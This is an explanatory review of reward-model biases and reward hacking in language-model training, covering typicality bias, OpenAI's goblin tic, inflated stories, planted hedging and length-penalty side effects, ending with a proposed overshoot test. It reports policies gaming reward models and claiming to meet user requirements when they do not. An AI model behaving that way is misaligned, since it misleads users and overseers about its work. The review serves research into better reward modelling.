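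Training a model on an author's complete works changed the results. Ordinary readers then preferred the model's passage in 68.9% of pairs, and trained writers did in 62.2%. The trained writers evidently had no fixed objection to machine writing once its usual faults were gone. They can also be drawn to easy prose. After learning that some of the passages they had preferred were machine-written, one writer said they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

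### A preference for the familiar

Labelers may also prefer text that reads like what they have seen before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar things more, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written. They model a labeler's reward as

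r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here x is the request, y is the reply, and r_true is how well the reply does its job. The term π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, would write that reply. If α is above zero, labelers give extra credit to typical replies.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from an earlier HelpSteer dataset. Labelers had rated the two replies in each pair equally correct but had rated their helpfulness separately. The researchers measured how predictable each reply was to a base model, averaged over its tokens. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so labelers tended to find predictable replies more helpful.

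But of two equally correct replies, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a labeler who preferred it for those reasons wouldn't be biased. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell when it was either very predictable or very unpredictable, so typical text deserves some credit.

The bias grows when a developer trains a policy on it. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model, the best policy raises the base model's probabilities to the power

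γ = 1 + α/β

and then adjusts them for true quality. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2. A reply that was four times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes sixteen times as likely. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this to explain why a chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee keeps telling the same one.

#### Typical isn't the same as extreme

Typicality bias usually works against exaggeration. "Hope your week is going well" appears in countless emails, while "Dearest Sam!!" is rare in a reminder about monthly figures. Suppose typicality is highest at a warmth of 4, satisfaction is highest at the user's ideal, and both fall off in the same way, but typicality half as steeply. For a user who wants a 5, the combined score peaks at about 4.7. For one who asks for a less friendly email and wants a 2, it peaks at about 2.7. Both users get a smaller change than they wanted.

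In the formula, π_ref(y|x) measures how typical a reply is for that request, and the typical reply may itself be exaggerated. In ordinary text, an email that someone describes as "friendly" may be much warmer than the average email. If the most typical response to the request is at 7, the score for the user who wants a 5 peaks at about 5.7, which is too warm. The same could happen with a request for "a sad story" if the most familiar sad stories involve a death. People can therefore favour an exaggerated reply only because it is familiar.

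The HelpSteer estimate measures how predictable replies are, not how intense they are, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't show how much of the preference for typical text passes to models trained on the data. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training after the base stage made language models' own writing more predictable but hardly increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. This is evidence against the strong claim that models simply absorb the labelers' taste for the familiar, although the judges in this study weren't conventional reward models.

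## What training against the scores does to a model's readings

Training a policy on a reward model's scores can turn a slight preference in those scores into an obvious pattern in the policy's replies. Tests on fixed pairs show which reply the reward model favours, but not how far training will shift a policy towards replies of that kind.

### A playful style and its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that ChatGPT picked up from a reward for a playful style. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin", mostly in metaphors, had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

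The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", to undercut pretension through playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The published part of the instructions doesn't mention goblins or specify how playful the model should be. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

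OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy personality during training. Its coding agent, Codex, compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward scored the outputs with those words higher.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI explains that training doesn't confine a rewarded habit to one setting, and that some of the model's outputs went back into training as examples to imitate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March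 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

This looks like over-reading, because a loose request for playfulness led to more creature words than people wanted. But the reward may have favoured the words themselves, which are only one sign of playfulness. The post tracks particular words and doesn't measure how playful the answers were overall, or how playful the people who chose Nerdy wanted them to be. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. Much of the annoyance came from repetition, as with "rather than" in research papers.

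The post also doesn't say that the reward was learned from human comparisons, and the reward could have come from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. The case shows that a reward for a loosely described style can favour a few conspicuous words, but it isn't direct evidence about reward models trained on preference data.

The spread also creates a problem for anyone who studies only finished models. The reward had applied only when the instructions asked for playfulness, but someone who saw goblins in answers to ordinary questions, where nobody had asked for it, would reasonably suspect a fixed preference for goblins.

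### Small differences between equally good answers

Vague requests usually have many good answers, and a reward model rarely gives them equal scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. One of their examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. These are some of the scores from an early Skywork reward model:

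| Answer | Won a title in 2019? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but their scores are 6.5 apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that more than 99% of people would prefer the answer "Strýcová" to "Hsieh". The correct answer "Farah" also scored lower than the wrong answer "Sock".

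Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on questions with several correct answers. They treated two scores as equal if they differed by no more than a tenth of the normalised spread among the answers to that question. The reward models scored correct answers clearly above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal scores in only 35% to 45% of pairs of equally good answers.

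A reward model can have this fault even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward model adds to each score an irrelevant amount spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. A worse answer will never score higher than a better one, but the scores of two equally good answers will differ by more than a tenth of a step with probability (1 − 0.1)², or 81%.

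#### How training uses the differences

In a common training algorithm called GRPO, the policy writes a group of replies to one request, and the algorithm makes each reply more or less likely according to

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a user would be equally happy with any of four emails. The reward model gives three of them 1.0 and the fourth, which has an extra compliment, 1.2. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the fourth email has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If the fourth email had scored 1.002, its advantage would still be 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. When all the replies are good, the irrelevant difference is all the policy can learn from. After enough training, most emails will have the extra compliment, and if the score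 keeps rising with compliments, an email with two extra compliments will then have the advantage.

Some developers leave out the division, which makes small gaps matter less. But the policy still moves towards the higher score.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by planting a preference for hedging in the training data. In 80% of their training pairs, one answer followed the user's instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a reward model on these pairs and then a policy against the reward model. The policy at first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. After 32 training steps, its answer to a riddle was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". After 112 steps, all three sentences in the printed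 excerpt of its answer contained "possibly".

This is close to a controlled demonstration of the argument about missing comparisons. Whenever two answers in the training data differed in hedging, the hedged one won, so the data contained no example to show the reward model that an answer could hedge too much. But the preference for hedging was fixed and did not depend on the request. When hedging pairs made up 10% of the data, the policy's performance also fell, but it did not overuse hedging as obviously.

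Their remedy is to ignore small differences between scores. They run the reward model several times with a few of its internal units randomly switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group replies whose scores are probably equivalent and give every reply in a group the same whole-number reward. In the hedging experiment, the policy trained this way settled on a sensible answer to the riddle. With real reward models, the change improved results on maths and instruction-following tests in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that discrete rewards delayed reward hacking in conversations that called for empathy.

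Grouping should help most where a reward model slightly favours a warmer email among several good ones. It wouldn't help if the reward model confidently scored the email at 9 far above the one at 5, because the two would fall into different groups and the email at 9 would still win.

### Stories that grow past their prompts

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the most detailed list of what a policy does to please a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained a Qwen model to write short stories against a Bradley-Terry reward model that had learned from people's choices between stories. In a second run, they added penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to favour.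 It could add one new penalty each time, and a second model checked every story against the current list. The training reward was

r(x,y) = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

Baldo and colleagues also measured quality with a creative-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
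|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher reward but worse stories, at least according to a benchmark judged by the same language model that had written the penalties. In a parallel experiment on counselling, two other judges confirmed the pattern.

The run with penalties produced a list of 15 flaws, and several are plainly forms of excess. Some stories ran well over 2,000 words, far longer than the prompt's idea could support, while lower-scoring stories for the same prompt were more focused. Some continued past their natural ending with paragraphs of sentimental reflection. Others raised the stakes to a cosmic scale. In one, a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent.

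The list can't show that excess is more common than its opposite, because the language model was instructed to report only flaws in the higher-scoring stories and was given "length inflation" as a typical example. The method could also find the opposite fault, since one penalty in a later counselling run was for replies as short as "Night."

Without penalties, the policy settled on a single theme by the end of training, when almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. That counts against over-reading, which would make an epic prompt more epic and a quiet one quieter. A fixed preference for grand stakes, amplified by training, explains this better. The excess length is harder to classify because the prompt writers never said how long a story they wanted.

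Training has similar effects on image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that training against the reward model HPS led to over-saturated, unrealistic pictures, even when a second reward checked that the right objects were present. In the earlier experiments on faces, the faces became more attractive even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

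#### Explaining how good the answer is

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) measured how much longer answers became. They trained two versions of a Qwen model on writing tasks, mostly in Chinese. One version trained against a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number, or scalar. The other, called Writing-Zero, trained against a model that writes a critique of two answers and then scores both. The table also includes a model trained only on example answers. The table's last column is the total length minus the explanation.

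| Model | Average length | Part that explains or praises the answer | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against scalar scores | 1,872 | 417 | 1,455 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 1,234 |
| Trained on example answers only | 1,251 | 125 | 1,126 |

About three fifths of the difference between the first two models consists of passages where the model explains how well its answer meets the user's requirements. Jia and colleagues note that such passages appear even when the answer doesn't meet those requirements. This resembles the suggestion that labelers look for signs that a reply did what the user asked. A policy can supply those signs directly by stating that the email is now friendlier.

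The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scalar scores, because Jia and colleagues also changed the training algorithm. The scalar reward model was the more accurate of the two on the paper's own writing comparisons, at 64.7% against 57.5% on creative and cultural writing. The policy trained against it still sometimes produced gibberish, yet it got the highest score of any model they tested on a public writing benchmark.

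The choice of reward mattered less when Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that had already learned from examples. People judged 166 pairs of answers. The version trained with critiques won 28, the version trained with scalar scores won 18, and 120 were ties. A result of 28 to 18 isn't clearly different from an even split. None of these figures measures what length users wanted.

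### Removing one excess and getting another

A developer who sees answers getting too long can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues used this reward in the experiment on overconfidence:

r(x,y) = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A small Llama model was trained four times at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.72 points, so a shorter reply can get a somewhat lower score from the reward model and still have a higher total.

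| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues call the result reward bias substitution. The penalty makes one way of raising the score less effective, so training shifts to another that is correlated with it. Dropping hedges shortens an answer, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway, so it raises the score in two ways. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the fall in accuracy.

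The side effect may be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies to people who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although in the training experiment the policy didn't become significantly more likely to give in to users. For the same reason, penalising exclamation marks in emails might lead to more compliments instead, though nobody seems to have tested that.

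Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In their counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs, in which a good reply beat one with a known flaw, to the reward model's original 30,000 training pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it still got worse on the benchmark as its score rose, though mostly through different habits from the earlier policy's. The penalty for one-word replies came from this run, so in some cases the policy had gone from saying too much to saying too little.

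A correction can also look successful only because the test mixes replies to different requests. Lamparth and colleagues rechecked a published method for removing the link between length and score. Across all replies to a set of general questions, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original link with length. On maths problems, all five reward models tested favoured longer replies after the correction. Training algorithms such as GRPO compare replies to the same request, so these preferences would affect the policy even when the average correlation across all replies is close to zero.

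### Do finished models overshoot?

If training against reward models teaches policies to exaggerate, a finished chatbot might do too much when asked for a small change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how closely chatbots make the changes that users request. They gave the chatbots news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and summaries of television episodes, with requests such as "make this slightly more formal". They used simple formulas to rate each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality (calculated from the mix of parts of speech), variety of vocabulary and length.

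Each text is then a point with four coordinates. Let z₀ be the original, z* the target and ẑ the chatbot's rewrite. The study splits the error z* − ẑ into a part along the line from z₀ to z* and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / (size of the requested change)

side effects = (size of the error at right angles) / (size of the actual change)

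In the study of edited replies, miscalibration was the rate at which a reward model disagreed with people. Chang and colleagues instead use the word for a change that is too large or too small, and their measure doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a text has a formality of 0.3 and the target is 0.6. A rewrite at 0.9 makes twice the requested change and a rewrite at 0.3 makes none, but both have a miscalibration of 1.

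Chang and colleagues chose the targets at random rather than taking them from users. They wrote "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and neither word in between. To avoid penalising a chatbot for not knowing these limits, they rounded the requested and actual changes to the same three bands. A rewrite that overshot its target but stayed within the same band therefore counted as correct.

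The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three qualities of a text at once. Larger and newer models generally had lower miscalibration. For example, the median fell from 0.667 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the one with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. The best median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3, so unrequested changes were about as large as the movement in the requested direction. Models asked to make a text harder to read also tended to make it more formal, and had more trouble making it harder to read but less formal. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, date from 2025, so current chatbots may do better.

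Some of the miscalibration came from changing the text too little. In a smaller test with requests to change one quality, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model returned the text unchanged 13% of the time. In the main test, its miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when Chang and colleagues dropped the instruction to leave everything else alone and added specific suggestions for the rewrite. The original instruction may have led it to change too little. These results don't rule out overshoot in other rewrites, but they don't support the idea that chatbots usually go too far.

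Even a clear finding of overshoot wouldn't show that a reward model caused it. A chatbot also learns from ordinary text, example answers and the company's instructions, and any of these could give it an exaggerated idea of "friendly". One of Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges, for instance, began to favour scrambled stories after learning from example answers, before any preference training.

#### Training towards an exact target

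Chang and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model with their own formula as the reward. This reward peaks at the target and falls on both sides, unlike the straight line in the overshoot argument. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality.

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
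| Penalty for miscalibration only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Penalty for side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Penalty for total distance from the target | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Penalising only one kind of error made the other worse, as it did for the image editor that learned from counts of missing and unrequested changes. Penalising the total distance greatly improved the size of the requested change and left side effects roughly unchanged.

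One of the rewrites shows what such a reward can miss. The request was to make a news story about a talent show judge "much more informal", and the trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter" and later describes her as "all like super angry". By the formula, its formality is almost exactly right, because the target was close to the bottom of the scale and the rewrite reached the bottom. Nearly all the remaining error was in reading difficulty, which rose because the filler words made the sentences longer. Many readers would call the result a caricature. Chang and colleagues picked this example because it differed so much from the original, so it isn't typical. This stage of training used no reward model trained on human comparisons, and going past the target earned no extra reward. The exaggeration came from a formula that counts adverbs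 and interjections and doesn't distinguish a relaxed news story from a parody of one.

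## A test that would settle the question

To measure overshoot directly, a researcher needs replies at several known levels of one quality and a record of the level the requester wanted. Nobody seems to have published such a test for text reward models. The standard evaluations measure other things, and the closest experiments study models that produce outputs rather than score them.

### What current evaluations leave out

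*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 requests in six areas. In most areas, each request has one good reply and three bad ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the good one highest. Three of the areas are close to the problem of vague requests. The last column gives the results for the model with the best overall score, a Skywork model based on Llama.

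| Area | Requests | What makes a reply wrong | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Focus | 495 | It drifts away from what the user asked | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | It gives a wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 81.2% |

None of these areas tests whether a reward model can judge how much of a quality a request calls for. A program can check whether a reply contains the letter u, but no reply can obey that rule too strongly. The gushing email to Sam wouldn't count as off topic either. Ties comes closest, because "Name a color of the rainbow" has many acceptable answers, as "a bit friendlier" does. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. But Ties treats each answer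 as either right or wrong, so it doesn't test degrees of error, such as whether an email is slightly too warm or far too warm. A reward model that favoured replies with three times the requested change could get full marks in all three areas.

Other evaluations have similar gaps. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's rubric when the replies are about equally good. That is closer to measuring intentions, but a written rubric removes much of the vagueness. RM-Bench, described in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), tests whether reward models notice small differences in content and resist biases about style. It treats style as a distraction, but someone who asks for a friendlier email wants the style to change.

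*HARVE* (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good reply and a faulty one. In some pairs, the fault is agreeing too much with the user. A reward model that penalised every sign of agreement or warmth might do well on those pairs and still give a low score to the kinder email a user wanted.

### Getting the direction right and the distance wrong

The closest thing to a direct test is *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026), in which language models guessed a colour from a name such as "faded old rose". A program that knew the intended colour then gave corrections such as "make it darker and more green". Over 1,000 names, three rounds of corrections reduced the average distance to the target from 42.3 to 22.2, on a scale where equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. Only 38 of the final guesses came within 5 units.

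A separate experiment measured how far the models moved a colour. When asked to make a starting colour "a little", "somewhat" or "much" more red, Qwen3-14B typically moved it by 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units respectively. These steps were in the right order, but if a colour needed to be 24 units redder, asking for "much more red" would typically overshoot by 52 units, leaving the colour further from the target than when it started.

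Loyola and colleagues give a formula for when this happens. If v is the change needed and u is the change made, then

new squared error − old squared error = |u|² − 2v·u

When the requested change and the actual change lie along one line, an edit in the right direction makes the draft worse if it goes more than twice as far as the user wanted. For example, if a user wants to raise an email's warmth from 3 to 5, any version warmer than 7 is worse than the untouched draft.

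The researchers reduced these errors without retraining by choosing the phrase whose typical effect on each model was closest to the change needed. On 128 new starting colours, the average error after one correction fell from 12.4 to 6.9 for Qwen3-14B, and from 11.1 to 5.9 for Google's Gemma 4 12B.

This is only indirect evidence about reward models, since nothing in the experiment scored the colours. It also doesn't show that models exaggerate mild requests. "A little", the nearest phrase to "a bit", produced a tiny step towards red, and the excessive step came from "much".

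Similarly, *GenCtrl* (2026) found that small language models strongly overshot the requested level of formality, even when the feedback stated both that level and the level of their last attempt. But the models also tended to produce formal text in general. This tendency looks like exaggeration when the request is for more formality, so a test has to include requests for less.

### Collecting requests and wishes

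A test of reward models could begin with people who each have two drafts they want to change, one that seems too cold and one that seems too warm. They would write a short request about each draft in their own words. Reversing the wording of a request for a friendlier email wouldn't be enough, because the person who wrote it never wanted that email to be colder and so couldn't say how cold it should be.

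The drafts should start at different levels of warmth. In Tabach's experiment, the choice of degree word explained about 65% of the variation in the model's answers when the starting share was 25% or less, but under 7% when it was between 32% and 75%. If reward models behave similarly, a test that used only very cold drafts could be misleading about the effect of "a bit".

Authors would first edit their own drafts to show what they had in mind, before seeing any alternatives. They would then see versions at every level, in random order, and choose the one they would send. Finally, they would write a second request, stating explicitly how much to change, such as "add a greeting and a thank-you, but don't praise Sam".

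#### Pairing vague requests with explicit ones

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used paired requests to study agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote a full specification and six variants in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They judged all seven versions against the same intended task, so a difference in results could be traced to the ambiguous or missing information rather than to a harder task.

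Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full specifications and 25.0% of runs with an ambiguous goal. When the constraints were missing, they finished the task as often as before but never succeeded, because every finished run broke a rule omitted from the request.

That last result shows a limit that the email test would share. An agent can't reliably follow a rule nobody has stated, and no reader can work out from "a bit friendlier" exactly how warm an email its author wants. A large error on one vague request therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model. The test should measure whether the errors go in the same direction on average. Other people should also read each request and draft and pick the version they think the author wanted, to show how well anyone could do.

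Testing explicit requests alone also isn't enough, because the results may not carry over to vague ones. In AM-Bench, the two GPT models that did best with full specifications came fourth and fifth out of five when Huang and colleagues averaged over the incomplete versions.

#### Checking that the explicit request is more explicit

A longer request can still be vague. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call a description "soft" to the extent that it allows several valid interpretations. They asked 62 people about 50 descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Participants first wrote how they would interpret some of the descriptions, then learned what softness meant and rated how soft other descriptions were. Descriptions rated as softer tended to have drawn more distinct interpretations (a correlation of 0.73).

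Participants also read conversations in which someone clarified a description step by step. When each step narrowed the meaning, the average softness rating fell by 1.94 points on a five-point scale. But when a later statement contradicted an earlier one, the rating fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53, so the description ended up vaguer than it began. A request for an email that is "warm, but professional, but not stiff" might also end up vaguer than it began.

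In the email test, other people should therefore rate how open each request is. Holter and colleagues also offer a way to estimate this without human raters. A language model writes ten ways to measure the quality described, and a program calculates how different they are. These estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.74. With a softness rating for every request, a researcher could check whether overshoot grows steadily as requests get vaguer, which would be stronger evidence than a single comparison between vague and explicit requests.

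### Writing replies at known levels

Each draft needs versions at five or more levels of warmth. Eleven would be better, from five steps cooler than the draft to five steps warmer, with the draft at 0. The deadline, the request for the figures and the length should stay the same throughout. Length is harder to keep constant because the warm emails in the opening example are also the long ones, but writers could add neutral phrases to the cooler versions to match the length of the compliments. If several writers each produce a full set, one writer's habits are less likely to determine the result.

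Graded levels have a precedent in speech. *StyleBench* (2026) uses three-turn dialogues in which a speaking style gets steadily stronger or weaker while the words stay the same.

Independent people should then confirm the levels by judging which of two versions is warmer. Holter and colleagues found that comparisons matched the intended order of their descriptions slightly better than ratings did (0.85 against 0.81). The Bradley-Terry formula can turn such comparisons into a scale where equal steps mean an equal chance that people will call the higher version warmer. Neighbouring versions have to be close enough that people sometimes disagree, because unanimous choices would put an infinite gap between them.

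The people who confirm the levels shouldn't see the request, because a warmth of 3 must mean the same thing under every request. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 labelling guide instead rates length on a five-point scale relative to what the prompt calls for, so the same reply can get a high rating for one request and a low one for another. That is useful for judging quality, but here it would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

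### Finding the peak

Each reward model would score all eleven versions of a draft under the vague request and again under the explicit one, with a few paraphrases of each because small changes in wording can change the order of the scores. The highest-scoring level gives a rough peak, and the scores on either side of it give a better estimate. If r₀ is the highest score, at level a, and r₋ and r₊ are the scores one step below and above, a parabola through the three points peaks at

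a + (r₊ − r₋) / (2(2r₀ − r₋ − r₊))

For example, suppose the versions at +2, +3 and +4 score 1.02, 1.92 and 1.82. The correction is 0.80 / 2.00 = 0.4, so the peak is at +3.4. The researcher subtracts the author's choice from the peak to get the overshoot for that request, then averages the overshoots across requests.

### An invented example

Suppose such a test gave these results for one reward model. The numbers are invented and show steps from the draft.

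| Request for a friendlier email | Authors' average choice | Average peak of the scores | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.1 | 3.4 | +1.3 |
| Explicit | 2.1 | 2.5 | +0.4 |

The reward model prefers emails that are warmer than the user wanted, by 1.3 steps when the request is vague and 0.4 steps when it is explicit. That 0.9-step difference doesn't prove over-reading. A fixed preference for warmth would also cause less overshoot on explicit requests if explicit wording made the score fall more steeply as emails moved away from the warmth the user wanted. A fall 3.25 times as steep would explain the whole difference without any over-reading.

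The authors' other drafts, the ones that seemed too warm, can separate the two explanations. Suppose the authors asked vaguely for less friendliness and chose −2.1 on average. Write o₊ for the overshoot on requests for more warmth and o₋ for the overshoot on requests for less. If over-reading exaggerates both kinds of request equally and a fixed taste adds the same amount to both, then

over-reading = (o₊ − o₋) / 2

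fixed taste = (o₊ + o₋) / 2

With o₊ at 1.3, three possible results for the less friendly request would lead to very different conclusions.

| Peak for "a bit less friendly" | Overshoot | Over-reading | Fixed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.4 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| −2.6 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| −0.8 | +1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

A peak at −0.8 would point to a fixed taste, and a peak at −3.4 to over-reading. The result in the middle row would also fit the results for explicit requests well, since it suggests a fixed taste of 0.4 that remains when the request is explicit, plus 0.9 of over-reading that disappears.

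The same data can help test whether the reward model averages many readings. If it accurately averaged what the authors wanted, its scores would peak near 2.1, so such an average couldn't explain a peak at 3.4. But 2.1 could be warmer than most authors wanted, so the researcher should report the median choice as well as the average.

Other readers' guesses would help identify the cause. If they also guessed that authors wanted about 3.4, the reward model may have learned a common human misreading. If they guessed about 2.1, the error more likely arose in training, perhaps from gaps in the comparisons.

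The reward model in this example scores a fixed set of versions, so the test doesn't yet measure the effect of search. To measure it, the researcher could have a chatbot write 16, 64 and 256 replies to each request, then ask people to place the reply the reward model scores highest in each set on the same warmth scale. If the chosen replies got warmer as the sets grew, best-of-N sampling would be making the overshoot worse.

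### How the result could mislead

#### Edits that change more than warmth

An edit that adds warmth may also add something else that the reward model likes or dislikes. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) gives examples of such side effects. When Llama 3 8B edited text to be more humorous, the result was more melodramatic than a control in 100% of comparisons and more offensive in 99%. Edits for passion made text more heavy-handed in 95%.

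Even small edits can have side effects. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an edit meant only to add a mention of the source changed the reply "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2, but the edit had also made "system" plural, which fits the question better and may account for some of the gain.

Removing a quality cleanly seems harder than adding it. When He and colleagues simply told GPT-5-mini to add or remove a quality, it rated its own additions 9.4 out of 10 and its removals 8.0. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated them 9.4 and 8.4. GPT-5-mini's rating for removals rose to 9.3 when the procedure first located the exact words responsible for the quality. In the email test, poor removals would mainly affect the cooler versions, which are needed to distinguish over-reading from a fixed taste.

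As a safeguard, the version at 0 can be a rewrite of the draft that leaves its warmth unchanged, so that all eleven versions have been edited. A reward model that gives edited text lower scores would then penalise them all about equally. *BiasReducer* handles a similar problem by training a separate feature to capture whatever its rewrites have in common, which keeps those shared effects out of its measures of length or confidence.

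#### Authors who change their minds

People don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better.

If authors' choices vary at random, the average overshoot becomes less certain but doesn't change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deals with inconsistency by testing its models only on strong preferences. That would be a mistake here because, like the filters described earlier, it would discard the close choices that help locate an author's ideal point.

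A consistent shift is a bigger problem. Authors might see the warmer versions and realise they like them, or come to find a mild version too plain. Holter and colleagues note that people may discover what matters to them only after seeing how a system has applied their description. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had people decide which emails were worth having an AI draft, then rank urgency, effort, novelty and the sender's importance by how much they mattered. The rankings predicted their choices poorly.

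This is why authors should edit their own drafts before they see the options. Suppose their edits averaged 1.6 on the warmth scale, but their later choices averaged 2.1. The reward model in the example would then overshoot the edits by 1.8 and the choices by 1.3. I think the later choice is the better standard for a finished email, because it is the one the author would send, but a researcher should report both. If the later choices were as warm as the emails the reward model scores highest, the authors would prefer that much warmth too.

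The range of options could also influence the choice, since people often avoid the ends of a scale. Some authors should therefore see versions only up to +3 and others up to +5. If the second group chose warmer emails, the average of 2.1 would partly reflect the range of options offered.

#### Scores that never turn down

Some reward models might give their highest score to the version at +5. The true peak could then be at 5 or higher, or the score might never peak, so recording it as 5 could understate the overshoot. The researcher should write and test even warmer versions. If the score keeps rising, the researcher should record the peak as "at least 5". The researcher can still calculate the median peak if fewer than half the requests end this way, but not the average.

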